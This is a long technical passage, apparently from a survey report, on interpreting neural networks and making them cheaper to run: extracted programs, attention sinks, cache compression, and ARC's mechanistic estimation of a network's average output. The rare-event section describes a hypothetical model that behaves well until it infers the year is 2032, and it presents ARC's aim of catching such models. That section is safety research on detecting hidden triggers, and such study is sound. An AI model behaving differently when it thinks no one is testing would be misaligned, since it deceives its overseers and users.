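The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers, compared with 21 for MIPS. On binary addition, which MIPS solved exactly, the extracted program was only 99% accurate. The extracted programs also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as a moving average, which MIPS cannot represent. The networks were small and sized for each task, and the researchers had left out tasks whose rules the formula search couldn't express.

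This design would be difficult to scale up because each component handles so little information. A computation that draws on many positions has to combine them over several layers, so the network may need more layers for longer inputs. Zhang, Bi and colleagues accept this loss of power in exchange for readable code. Both methods also require training a new network from scratch, which is a larger obstacle for anyone hoping to translate existing models.

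### Starting from a known algorithm

Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, start with an algorithm rather than extracting one from a trained network. They set a network's weights so that it carries out the algorithm exactly, then train it on real data while penalising changes to the weights, so that the algorithm should still roughly explain what the network does.

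One example is classifying textures, such as types of material or land seen from above. The algorithm, the scattering transform, compares an image with small ripple patterns of different sizes and directions. It takes the strength of each response, repeats the comparison on the results and averages over an area. The averages describe a texture without depending much on where each detail appears.

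If Θ₀ stands for the original weights and Θ for the trained ones, the penalty is

λ‖Θ − Θ₀‖²

A larger λ keeps the network closer to the algorithm. The researchers also derived a bound on how much worse the network can do on new images than on its training images. The main part of the bound is proportional to R/√M, where R is the largest distance the weights may move and M is the number of training images. Halving R therefore lowers the bound about as much as using four times as many training images.

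In tests on four image collections, the method was more accurate than the alternatives when there were very few training images. With more images, it remained competitive on three collections. On the fourth, whose images look least like textures, a network that kept the original ripple patterns fixed and learned other layers was more accurate. The ripple patterns in the trained network still resembled the original ones, which supports the claim that the explanation still roughly holds after training.

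But the original algorithm doesn't explain what training added, which is the part that might contain something new. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues don't turn the trained network back into a program, and there is no reason to expect the network to run faster than the algorithm it came from. The method also has to start from a suitable algorithm, and nobody has one for general language.

### Would the programs be new, or cheaper?

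Most of these programs carry out rules that people already knew. Michaud and colleagues point out that MIPS learns without human code and could therefore discover new algorithms. Their benchmark could hardly show this, because they wrote the list of tasks themselves. The long sorting program was new in a sense, but worse than the methods people use.

The Discrete Transformer gave a more interesting result on a simulated spring. Its usual formula computes each output y from the two previous outputs and the current input x:

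y(t) = y(t−1) − y(t−2) + x(t)

When the researchers hid those two outputs from the network, it learned a different formula:

y(t) = −y(t−3) + x(t) + x(t−1)

The formulas are equivalent, as one can check by writing out y(t−1) with the first formula and substituting the result back into that formula. The second has the same number of terms, so it saves no work, but it shows that restricting a network can produce an alternative formula that nobody specified.

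None of the papers on finite-state machines, MIPS, Transformer Programs or the Discrete Transformer reports how much computation its programs take compared with the networks. For binary addition, the network takes an estimated 60 operations per pair of bits, and the MIPS program takes about five. An ordinary processor adds two whole numbers in a single instruction, so neither is a useful way to add. A Transformer Program keeps every step of its network and only changes how the steps are expressed, so any reduction in computation has to come from replacing multiplications with table lookups.

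If someone only wants a program that uses less compute and can describe the task precisely, a programmer or a language model can write the code directly. Extracting a program from a network would be most valuable for tasks that networks do well but nobody can describe precisely, such as continuing an arbitrary text. For those tasks, the software would also have to find the right variables, but these methods either rely on a few simple patterns in the network's states or require researchers to build the variables in before training.

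## Has knowledge of a model's internals made it run faster?

Small discoveries about the internals of large language models have changed how people run and build them, though nobody has turned a whole model into an ordinary program. The changes skip work that hardly affects the output or store data in less memory, but they don't replace the learned computation with a different procedure. Most of them concern attention, which takes more computation and memory as the text gets longer.

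An attention head computes two short vectors, a key and a value, for every token. When a later token arrives, the head compares that token's query, a third vector, with all the earlier keys. The better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value the head passes on. Earlier keys and values don't change, so software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them.

This cache can become larger than the model. Suppose a model has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and every key and value consists of 128 two-byte numbers. It then stores

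32 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token

where one factor of 2 is for the key and the value and the other is for the bytes. A text of 100,000 tokens takes 13.1 GB. Llama 3 8B has these dimensions, and its weights take about 16 GB, so the cache overtakes them at around 120,000 tokens. If half the heads kept only a few hundred tokens, the cache for 100,000 tokens would shrink to about 6.6 GB. The difficulty is knowing which heads can do without the rest of the text.

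### Attention that piles up on the first tokens

The simplest way to limit the cache is to keep only the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that models predict text far worse as soon as the first tokens leave the cache. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with a cache of the last 1,024 tokens. Caching the first four tokens and the last 1,020 instead reduced it to 5.40.

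What the four tokens meant hardly mattered, because replacing them with line breaks still gave 5.60. The researchers' explanation starts from the formula that turns a head's matching scores z into weights:

w_j = e^(z_j) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃) + …)

The attention weights always add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. Models therefore learn to put the unneeded weight on the first tokens, which every later token can attend to. Xiao and colleagues named these tokens attention sinks.

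Suppose the first token has a score of 8 and 100 other tokens have a score of 0. The first token gets 97% of the weight, and the others share 3%. If the first token leaves the cache, the others share 100%, so their contribution becomes about 31 times larger. Later layers never received such inputs during training.

StreamingLLM, the resulting method, always keeps the first four tokens and a window of recent ones. It needs no retraining, and perplexity stayed stable on texts of 4 million tokens. In one test, Xiao and colleagues gave the chat version of Llama 2 70B a continuous stream of school science questions. It got 91.4% right with StreamingLLM and 0.1% when it kept only the recent tokens, compared with 91.3% when it received each question separately.

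StreamingLLM was up to 22.2 times faster per token than the baseline, which recomputes the whole window for every new token. The baseline is slow, but it was the only other method that kept its quality on such long texts. A plain window is about as fast as StreamingLLM but loses quality on them. With StreamingLLM, a model can't use text that has left the window, so the method suits a long chat better than a question about an early page of a long report.

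### From a workaround to a design

The explanation also suggested a change to the models themselves. If heads need somewhere to put unneeded weight, a developer can provide it. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model with a special sink token at the start of every text, and that one token was then enough to keep it stable. Newer models use a learned number b for each head instead:

w_j = e^(z_j) / (e^b + e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

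With b = 8, the 100 ordinary tokens in the example again share 3% of the weight, even without the first token in the cache. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes such a term in every head of its two open-weights models, where attention in alternate layers reaches back only 128 tokens. DeepSeek (2026) uses the same term in its V4 models and cites the StreamingLLM paper for it.

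Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) provides the best evidence that this term matters. It compares versions of a model with 32 billion weights. In the "windowed" versions, some layers see only the last 128 tokens.

| Version | MMLU (general knowledge) | BBH (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 57.3 | 54.7 |
| Windowed, without the extra term | 54.9 | 52.4 |
| Windowed, with the extra term | 58.3 | 56.1 |

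The windowed version with the extra term also matched or beat full attention on four long-text tests. The finished MiMo-V2-Flash uses windows in 39 of its 48 layers, which Xiaomi says reduces cache and attention computation nearly sixfold for long texts. The larger model in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) uses them in 60 of 70 layers. Developers used short windows before attention sinks were discovered, but those earlier models lost accuracy when the windows were very small or were used in most layers.

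This is the clearest case of an explanation leading to a more efficient model. Someone could have found the four-token trick by trial and error, but the extra term follows from understanding why the first tokens matter. The explanation was only partial, though. Xiaomi says the theory of attention sinks is still an open research topic and that it relied on its own tests. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies and finds that practical use began in 2023, a year before most work on the causes.

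In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Wang and colleagues found another remedy by comparing over 30 variants of attention at Alibaba. The best variant adds a gate that multiplies each number in a head's output by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor depends on the current token, so the gate can switch a head off when processing some tokens and not others. In a model with 15 billion weights, the gate lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76, while adding the same number of weights as extra attention heads lowered it only to 5.95. The gate also reduced the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%.

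The gate improves the model while adding at most 2% to its running time. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, report that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next already uses it, and call the existing explanation of its effect "largely phenomenological". Their own mathematical account of how the gate weakens attention sinks came after the gate was in use.

### Heads that fetch distant text

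StreamingLLM treats all attention heads alike, but some need the whole text. Given "The best fruit is orange. What is the best fruit? Orange.", one head in Llama 2 7B attends from the question back to the earlier "orange". Researchers call such heads retrieval heads. Many others, called streaming heads, attend mainly to the first tokens and the most recent ones.

Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, keep the full cache only for retrieval heads. To find them, they give each key-value head a number α between 0 and 1 and mix two versions of its output:

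output = α · (attention to everything) + (1 − α) · (attention to first and recent tokens)

They hide ten random passkeys in a long text and have the model repeat them at the end. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only the α values (256 in Llama 3 8B). It minimises the difference between the model's final activations and those with full attention, while a penalty pushes every α towards zero. A head whose α stays high needs the distant text. Training takes several hours on eight GPUs.

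A quarter of the attention heads in Llama 2 7B and half of those in Llama 3 8B needed the full cache. The table compares each model with its full-attention version on the same GPU.

| Model | Heads with full cache | Memory | Speed of generating text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25% | up to 2.55 times less | up to 2.18 times faster |
| Llama 3 8B | 50% | up to 1.67 times less | up to 1.50 times faster |

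The savings are smaller than the factors of 4 and 2 one might expect, partly because the weights also take up memory. Accuracy hardly changed. With half the cache, Llama 3 70B scored 79.35% on MMLU and 47.1% on a programming test, compared with 79.38% and 47.9% with the full cache. StreamingLLM scored 5.6% on the programming test with half the cache.

DuoAttention depends on measuring which heads matter, and α doesn't explain what a head computes. Earlier methods identified retrieval heads by their attention patterns. Xiao and colleagues found that measuring a head's effect on the output worked much better. But they used rough knowledge of what the heads do to decide what to measure. Training α on ordinary text instead of passkeys gave worse results, because a model can predict most ordinary words from the few words before them.

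Newer open models have a similar division, but it is between whole layers and is set before training. In gpt-oss and MiMo, some layers attend to the whole context and the rest attend only to the most recent 128 tokens. DuoAttention can therefore save less in these models, and nobody has to identify retrieval heads to build them. The design didn't come from research on retrieval heads either, since OpenAI traces its alternating layers back to GPT-3.

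### Architectures designed around recall

A more radical option replaces attention with a layer whose memory doesn't grow as the text gets longer. One common design stores a single table of 128 × 128 numbers per head and updates it with every token. At two bytes per number, each table takes 32,768 bytes, as much as one head's cache for 64 tokens. In the 32-layer example, the tables would take 8.4 MB in total.

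Early versions of such layers produced worse language models than attention did, and research on induction heads helped explain why. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. The two-head program that completed "a1b2b2a" in Friedman and colleagues' experiments works this way. Researchers designing H3, an architecture from 2022, tested existing fixed-memory layers for this ability. After reading "a 2 b 7 c 4 a", for instance, a model should answer 2. The existing layers did poorly, so the researchers built one that could store a token and compare it with later ones. H3 came close to a transformer's perplexity, and a small version that kept two attention layers did better than the transformer.

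*Zoology* (2023) then traced most of the remaining gap between attention and a related family of architectures to the same difficulty recalling information from earlier in the text. A 2024 follow-up, Based, combines exact attention over a short window with an approximation of attention that takes little compute and uses a fixed amount of memory.

Here a finding about mechanism gave designers a test they could use to improve their layers by trial and error. The finding also suggested a good reason to keep some attention. A fixed table can't hold an unlimited number of pairs such as "a 2", so a model that must be able to recall any of them needs memory that grows with the text, as attention's does. Qwen3-Next uses attention in every fourth layer and fixed-memory layers for the rest. It is hard to tell how much the work on induction heads influenced this design, because developers could also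 have arrived at it by training different mixtures of layers and keeping the best.

### Skipping inactive neurons

Most neurons in the MLP layers do nothing for a given token, so an inference program could skip them if it could predict which ones they were.

*Deja Vu* (2023) solves this with small predictors that estimate in advance which parts of the model the current token will need. It reports generating text more than twice as fast as FasterTransformer, Nvidia's optimised software for running transformers, without lowering quality. The predictors learn from recorded activations, so building them doesn't require knowing what any neuron represents.

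The method works less well on newer models because their gated neurons are rarely exactly zero, so skipping them introduces errors. Tigges et al. and inneratom-ai measured how many neurons newer models need, but they chose the neurons after computing all the activations. A predictor must choose neurons before the activations are known, so it will usually do worse.

Serving many users at once reduces the saving further. Software normally loads a layer's weights once for a whole batch of texts. If each of 32 texts needs its own random 10% of the neurons, at least one text needs any given neuron with a probability of

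1 − 0.9³² ≈ 97%

so the software has to load nearly everything anyway. Real texts overlap more than this, which helps somewhat.

Current open models get a similar saving from a mixture of experts, where a router picks a few experts for each token. The larger gpt-oss model has 128 experts per layer and uses four, so only 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion weights are used for each token. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion. The router is trained along with the rest of the model, and the design doesn't depend on anyone discovering inactive neurons. It also doesn't make the model more readable, which was the purpose of OpenAI's models with few nonzero weights.

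### Quantization and distillation

Quantization, one of the most widely used ways to make models more efficient, stores numbers with fewer bits and doesn't require an explanation of how the model computes. At 16 bits per weight, the larger gpt-oss model would take 234 GB. OpenAI stores the experts' weights at 4.25 bits each, which reduces the whole model to about 65 GB, small enough for a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. DeepSeek and Xiaomi also train their models to work with 4-bit numbers.

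Quantization works on the cache too. Using 4 bits per number instead of 16 reduces the 13.1 GB in the example to 3.3 GB, a larger saving than emptying half the heads. Xiao and colleagues combined DuoAttention with 8-bit weights and a 4-bit cache, and fitted 3.3 million tokens into one 80 GB GPU with Llama 3 8B, 6.4 times as many as with full attention at 16 bits.

Quantization doesn't reduce the number of operations, and it speeds them up only if the hardware supports the format. DeepSeek notes that the peak speed of current chips is no higher for multiplying a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number than for multiplying two 8-bit numbers.

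Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, and developers can do it without understanding how either model works. Xiaomi has published a distilled model with 9 billion weights, while the two original MiMo-V2.6 models use 15 and 42 billion per token. At two FLOPs per weight, excluding attention, the small model needs 18 billion FLOPs per token, compared with 30 and 84 billion for the originals. A distilled model is usually less capable than the model it imitates.

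Knowledge of internals can still make quantization work better. According to Su and colleagues, attention sinks occur alongside extreme activations that make it harder to run models at low precision. Four bits can represent 16 values. If the activations lie between −1 and 1, these values are about 0.13 apart. If a single activation is 100 and the range has to stretch from −100 to 100, they are about 13 apart, and the differences between the ordinary activations disappear. Gated attention reduces both the sinks and this problem.

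### What still grows with the text

Nearly all of these methods remove a constant share of the cost. The table applies several of them to the 32-layer example.

| What the cache keeps | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13.1 GB | 131 GB |
| Everything in half the heads, 320 tokens in the others | 6.6 GB | 65.6 GB |
| Everything, at 4 bits per number | 3.3 GB | 32.8 GB |
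| Everything in one layer out of six, 128 tokens in the others | 2.2 GB | 21.9 GB |
| 320 tokens in every head (StreamingLLM) | 0.04 GB | 0.04 GB |

Only StreamingLLM's cache stays the same size as the text gets longer. Its computation also grows more slowly. For a text of T tokens and a window of L, full attention makes on the order of T² comparisons and StreamingLLM about TL. It does this by discarding the middle of the text. Models made entirely of fixed-memory layers also avoid the growth, but they can recall only what fits in that memory. Keeping a few attention layers or retrieval heads to fix this makes the cache grow with the text again.

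DeepSeek's V4 models come closest to combining a small cache with access to the whole text. They merge the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into single entries. At a million tokens, their cache is about 2% of the size of a standard one with 8 key-value heads of size 128 and two-byte numbers. Some of their layers read only a fixed number of these entries for each new token. To choose them, the model must first score all the entries, so the work per token still grows with the text's length, though much more slowly. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) keeps this approach and uses plain windows in only two of its 40 layers. The compression is an engineering solution, and only the one extra term per head came from studying attention sinks.

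Skipping neurons and using a mixture of experts don't affect this growth, because they reduce the part of a forward pass that takes the same compute per token however long the text is. In the formula 2N + 2Lnd for FLOPs per token, they lower N, the number of weights in use. DuoAttention lowers n, the length of text a head attends to, for some heads, and StreamingLLM caps it for all heads.

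## Can a network's average output be computed without running it?

A smaller cache or a mixture of experts reduces the memory or computation needed for each run of a network. For questions about a network's average behaviour, such as how often it does something dangerous, not running the network at all would save the most. ARC has shown that this can work for one simple kind of network, an untrained wide multilayer perceptron with random weights.

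### The price of sampling

When sampling uses N runs, the mean squared error of the estimate is the variance of the output divided by N. If we write N as 1/ε², this becomes

mean squared error = ε² × variance of the output

With 10,000 runs, ε is 0.01, so the estimate is typically off by 1% of the output's standard deviation. Each additional correct digit takes 100 times as many runs. Sampling is hard to outperform because the formula depends on the network only through the output's variance, so it works equally well however complicated the network is.

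Sampling works poorly for rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability that all three hold is 10⁻¹⁸, so we would need about 10¹⁸ runs to expect a single catastrophe. Someone who knows how the detector works can instead estimate the probability of each condition separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results. Both run counts are minimums, because a one-in-a-million condition has a 37% chance of never occurring in a million runs, and estimating each probability to within about 10% takes 100 times as many runs.

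The shortcut works only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be a trillion times too low.

ARC cares about such small probabilities because a rare failure can become common when circumstances change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that works out the current year from every input and behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates in a newspaper article to 2032, but a capable model might notice other details that don't fit. Hilton hopes that analysing the model's internals could reveal, for instance, three neurons that together trigger the bad behaviour, even if nobody can construct an input that activates all three.

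### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling. An estimator receives the network's weights, an explanation of them, a tolerance ε and a context c. It has to estimate the network's average output for that context over all other inputs x. According to the conjecture, every architecture has an estimator, and every setting of its weights has an explanation, such that

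- the explanation is at most a constant factor longer than the list of weights;
- for every ε, the estimator takes at most a constant factor more time than 1/ε² runs of the network;
- the mean squared error over random contexts is no larger than sampling's, which is ε² times the average variance of the output;
- the estimator is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the structure of the network.

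The contexts prevent a trivial solution. If the estimator only had to find one average, the explanation could contain the answer and the estimator could copy it. With a context of 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ averages to estimate, too many to list, so the explanation has to contain information that helps estimate many of them.

The conjecture is very ambitious. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) points out that the conjecture would let someone estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. The estimate would have to come from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of the networks' strategies.

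ARC's argument for the principle is that sampling picks inputs at random, while someone who knows the structure of a computation should be able to choose what to check. Suppose a program reads 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1, but only the first ten bits matter, and the outputs for their 1,024 combinations follow no pattern. An estimator can use this explanation to ignore the other 90 bits. With time for 1,024 runs, it can try every combination and get the exact average, while sampling is typically off by 1.6 percentage points. With time for only 512 runs, it can check half of the combinations and assume that the rest average 50%. It is then typically off by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling. This modest improvement is why the principle is only that an estimator can match sampling. ARC expects much larger gains where a network has a lot of structure.

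The conjecture doesn't include a method for finding the explanation, so ARC also has a second version. In this version, an algorithm tracks the network's training and builds the explanation along the way, taking at most a constant factor more time than the training. If it took as long as the training, the developer would pay twice as much, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

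As with the advice in ARC's no-coincidence conjecture, people don't have to understand the explanation, because only the estimator uses it. Hilton concedes that "explanation" may be a poor word for it. Such an explanation could help predict a network's failure rate, and so pass a version of the prediction test, without giving people a usable description of how the network works. ARC therefore doesn't have to assume that suitable human concepts exist, but the success of its approach wouldn't show whether they do.

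### What counts as mechanistic

The last condition has no formal definition, but ARC's informal rule is that an estimate must never rely on the assumption that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by an ARC researcher, illustrates this with prime factors. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores 1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 otherwise. So 10 = 2 × 5 scores 1, and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 scores −1. The task is to estimate the average score.

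Suppose we check a million numbers and their scores add up to 1,000. Sampling divides 1,000 by a million and estimates 0.001. A mechanistic estimator might assume that scores are equally often 1 and −1, and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's. It counts every unchecked score as zero, divides 1,000 by 2³⁰, and estimates about 0.000001. Mathematicians have proved the first assumption but not the second. If either were wrong, the estimate could be very bad.

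The rule can require estimates that look perverse. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 100 tested inputs, but a simple analysis of its weights suggests an average of 0. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, while the mechanistic estimator must stay close to 0 unless the explanation contains a reason why the output is always 1. ARC accepts this because it wants to detect models that behave well only on the inputs people test. It also relies on its no-coincidence principle, the principle that if a network always outputs 1, there must be a reason that the explanation can state.

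An estimator doesn't have to avoid random numbers to count as mechanistic, and avoiding them isn't enough. It may choose at random which numbers to check, as long as it doesn't generalise from them. In ARC's own experiments, the estimator for some activation functions calculates an average by evaluating the function at 100 fixed points, which Wu and colleagues concede is arguably not mechanistic. Hilton says ARC can classify most cases with confidence, but admits that outsiders have no definition to apply. Without one, people can test particular estimators against sampling, but they can't prove or refute the principle as a whole.

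### From one neuron to a whole network

For a single neuron, a formula can replace sampling completely. Suppose the neuron's weighted sum z follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the neuron replaces negative sums with zero. This nonlinear function is called ReLU. The neuron's mean activation is

∫ z · e^(−z²/2) / √(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

with z running from 0 to infinity. An average of 100 samples has a standard error of about 0.058, so it will often be 0.34 or 0.46.

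The average output of a neuron in a later layer is harder to compute, because the neuron's input depends on many earlier neurons and on how their activations vary together. ARC describes this with cumulants, a series of numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure how lopsided a distribution is, along with relationships between three neurons at a time. For a Gaussian distribution, all cumulants from the third order up are zero, so these higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

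Cumulant propagation, a method ARC proposed in 2022, starts with the cumulants of the network's inputs and works forward through the layers:

1. It passes the cumulants through the layer's weights. If W is the matrix of weights, a list of means μ becomes Wμ and a table of covariances Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. Third-order cumulants are multiplied by the weights three times, and so on.
2. It passes them through the nonlinear function with a series expansion. For the mean activation of a neuron, the series begins

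   mean = g₀ + g₃κ₃/6 + g₄κ₄/24 + …

   where g₀ is the mean that a Gaussian input with the same mean and variance would give, κ₃ and κ₄ are the input's third and fourth cumulants, and g₃ and g₄ are numbers that depend on the nonlinear function.
3. It drops all cumulants above a chosen order K, with a few exceptions, and moves on to the next layer.

After the last layer, the estimated mean is the answer. Nobody has run the network on any input.

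To work through an example by hand, we can extend the six-weight network that computes the distance between x and y. We draw x and y independently from a standard Gaussian and add a second layer with one neuron, which subtracts 1 from the distance and applies ReLU. The new network outputs the amount by which the distance exceeds 1, or zero if it doesn't.

The two first-layer neurons each have a mean activation of 0.564 and a variance of 0.682. They are never active at the same time, so their covariance is −0.318. The input to the new neuron therefore has a mean of 0.564 + 0.564 − 1 = 0.128 and a variance of about 0.73. If that input were Gaussian, the mean output would be 0.408. But the input is lopsided, because a distance can be very large but never negative. Its third cumulant is 0.617 and g₃ is −0.082, so the next term in the series lowers the estimate by 0.008.

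| What the calculation includes | Estimated mean output |
|---|---|
| Mean and variance of each neuron | 0.533 |
| Covariance between the two neurons as well | 0.408 |
| Third cumulant as well | 0.400 |
| Exact answer | 0.399 |

Before rounding, the third estimate is off by about 0.0005. Sampling would need about two million runs for its typical error to be that small. The method did unusually well here. In small networks, adding higher cumulants can also make the estimate worse.

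### Why width helps

In a wide network with random weights, each neuron sums many weakly related activations. By the central limit theorem, these sums are close to Gaussian, and they get closer as the network gets wider. The cumulants that the method drops therefore shrink with width, and the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of neurons per layer.

Keeping more cumulants quickly increases the computation needed. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, about 66,000 entries in its table of covariances, 17 million in the third-order table and 4.3 billion in the fourth-order one. Judging by Wu and colleagues' operation counts, for a network with four hidden layers the simplest version takes about as much computation as two forward passes, and the version with all covariances takes the equivalent of several hundred. From the third order up, storing the tables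 more compactly reduces the computation by a further factor of about n without changing the result.

The method also has to treat variances and covariances differently. Covariances between different neurons shrink as the network gets wider, so the first term of their series is usually enough. The small example is an exception because its two neurons are exact opposites, and the first term alone would have given a covariance of −0.5 instead of −0.318. A neuron's variance doesn't shrink with width, so cutting off its series would leave an error however wide the network is. ARC therefore calculates variances separately and more exactly. When the researchers removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling with width and the method lost its advantage over sampling.

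### Results on random networks

Wu and colleagues published a proof and experiments in May 2026. At a fixed depth, one forward pass takes on the order of n² operations, so sampling takes about n²/ε² operations. Their best version of cumulant propagation reaches the same mean squared error with on the order of n/ε² operations, a factor of n fewer.

This theorem applies only when the weights are independent Gaussian random numbers, as they typically are before training, and the inputs are Gaussian too. The number of layers must stay fixed while the width grows. The proof covers only nonlinear functions that are polynomials, although the researchers expect it to extend to others and ran their main experiments with ReLU. The theorem also requires ε² to be at most on the order of 1/n². For a width of 256, sampling reaches that accuracy with roughly 65,000 runs, so the theorem doesn't establish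 an advantage for rough estimates.

The error in the theorem is also an average over many random networks, so the estimate for a particular network might be worse. But each estimate is still specific to one network, because the estimator computes it from that network's weights. Most earlier theory of wide random networks instead fixes the input and averages over all possible weights.

A theorem about growing width guarantees little about any particular width, so the researchers also tested networks with up to 256 neurons per layer. They determined each network's true average output by running it 17 billion times. With four hidden layers, the best versions of their method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the FLOPs. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its samples more evenly than chance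 does, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

The more efficient versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers, but with eight layers they did worse than sampling once they included fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error grows at most in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers, which roughly agrees with their measurements. With K = 3, doubling the depth would multiply this bound by eight, whereas sampling's error does not grow with depth. A width of 256 is small for a language model, and a greater width should help, but nobody has shown how to match sampling when depth grows along with width.

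The savings in FLOPs also don't yet translate into time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method is often slower than sampling on real hardware. It still beat sampling with two hidden layers, but generally by less than in FLOPs. The program spends most of its time on a small share of the operations, which run inefficiently in Python. It also processes many duplicate entries in the cumulant tables, which the published FLOP counts leave out. Excluding them lowers the count for the largest step with fourth-order tables to about 5/32 of the full figure. The FLOP results therefore show what better software might achieve. ARC expects the gap to close with more programming work. This is plausible because most of the FLOPs are matrix multiplications, but no one has done that work.

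### Rare events and training

The method has its greatest advantage over sampling when the event is rare. If an event has probability p, estimating p from N samples gives a mean squared error of about p/N, while always guessing zero gives an error of p². Sampling is therefore worse than guessing zero when p is below 1/N. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* notes that guessing zero is already extremely accurate in absolute terms. A useful method has to estimate p with an error that is small relative to p itself.

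Wu and colleagues tested this by estimating how often a value in a random network exceeds 3. They gave cumulant propagation about as much compute as running the network 5,695 times. With that much compute, sampling fails for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation's relative error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that limit, or about two in a million. It remained better than the alternatives they tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than the limit.

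Those alternatives did not include importance sampling, which favors inputs that are more likely to cause the event and then corrects for that bias. In earlier experiments that Hilton describes, on transformers with one to four layers, importance sampling beat ARC's best method for using the model's internals, which used only the last layer but did beat plain sampling. ARC moved to random networks partly because of this result. The 2026 paper therefore shows a clear advantage over plain sampling for rare events, but not over the best methods that treat the network as a black box.

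An estimate of a network's average loss can also replace the samples in training. Cumulant propagation consists of smooth formulas, so software can calculate how a small change to each weight would change the estimate, then adjust the weights to lower it. ARC calls this mechanistic training. Its appeal is again that the estimate could account for rare events that samples miss. If a dangerous event happens on one input in a billion, a model trained on 100 million inputs has a 90% chance of never encountering it.

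In a first test, Wu and colleagues trained a small network, 8 neurons wide, to imitate a random network with 16 neurons per layer. They treated the two as one larger network, so that means and covariances were enough to calculate the loss. If A and B are the outputs of the two networks, their average squared difference is

(mean of A − mean of B)² + variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

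The small network learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training at the same compute per step. The researchers suggest two reasons. First, their method has good guarantees only for random weights, and the weights stop being random during training. Second, sampling errors partly cancel out because they point in different directions at different steps, while a mechanistic estimate can be wrong in the same direction at every step.

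Fischer and colleagues had already trained small models this way in 2022, using means and covariances, on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. ARC extended the method to higher cumulants and worked out how large the errors are. So far, the potential benefit for rare dangerous events has been argued for but not tested, because the imitation test did not include any.

### Beyond these networks

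A related method estimates what share of all directions lies inside k random half-spaces at once, where a half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. This share equals the probability that all k neurons in a single random layer are active. ARC's algorithm adds one half-space at a time and, after each, replaces the result with its best approximation by a simple polynomial. Gabriel Wu (2025) named such methods deduction–projection estimators because they alternate between calculating a step and simplifying the result. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) reports that similar algorithms roughly match or beat sampling on random half-spaces and on counting the solutions of random logic formulas. They still do worse than sampling on the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones.

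These results support the matching sampling principle only in its easiest cases. When everything is random, there is no structure to point out, so the estimator needs no explanation. The results therefore don't test the claim that every network has a short enough explanation. ARC regards random networks as the base case of an argument that would have to continue through every step of training. Hilton announced that ARC started a public contest in May 2026 with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve its estimators for random networks. The later rounds have at least $100,000 in prizes.

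The reliance on Gaussian inputs is a further limit, since nobody has a formula for the distribution of prompts that people send to a chatbot. *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that how often people ask for homework help, for example, has to be measured and can't be deduced. ARC proposes learning about the inputs from samples and using deduction only for the network. In the simplest case, the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with an unknown mean. One can estimate that mean from the samples and then calculate the network's average output for the resulting distribution. This can be more accurate than averaging the network's outputs on the same samples, but it requires knowing roughly what kind of distribution the inputs come from.

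The restriction to random weights is the most serious, because an untrained network does nothing useful. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants much more important, including ones the method would drop. ARC suspects that an estimator for trained networks would need advice about which cumulants to keep, and that this advice would have to be updated after every training step.

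## Can weight-based estimates beat sampling for trained networks?

ARC's method for random networks works because the cumulants it drops are small. Training selects weights for their combined effect, so it can make some of those cumulants large.

### What training adds to the weights

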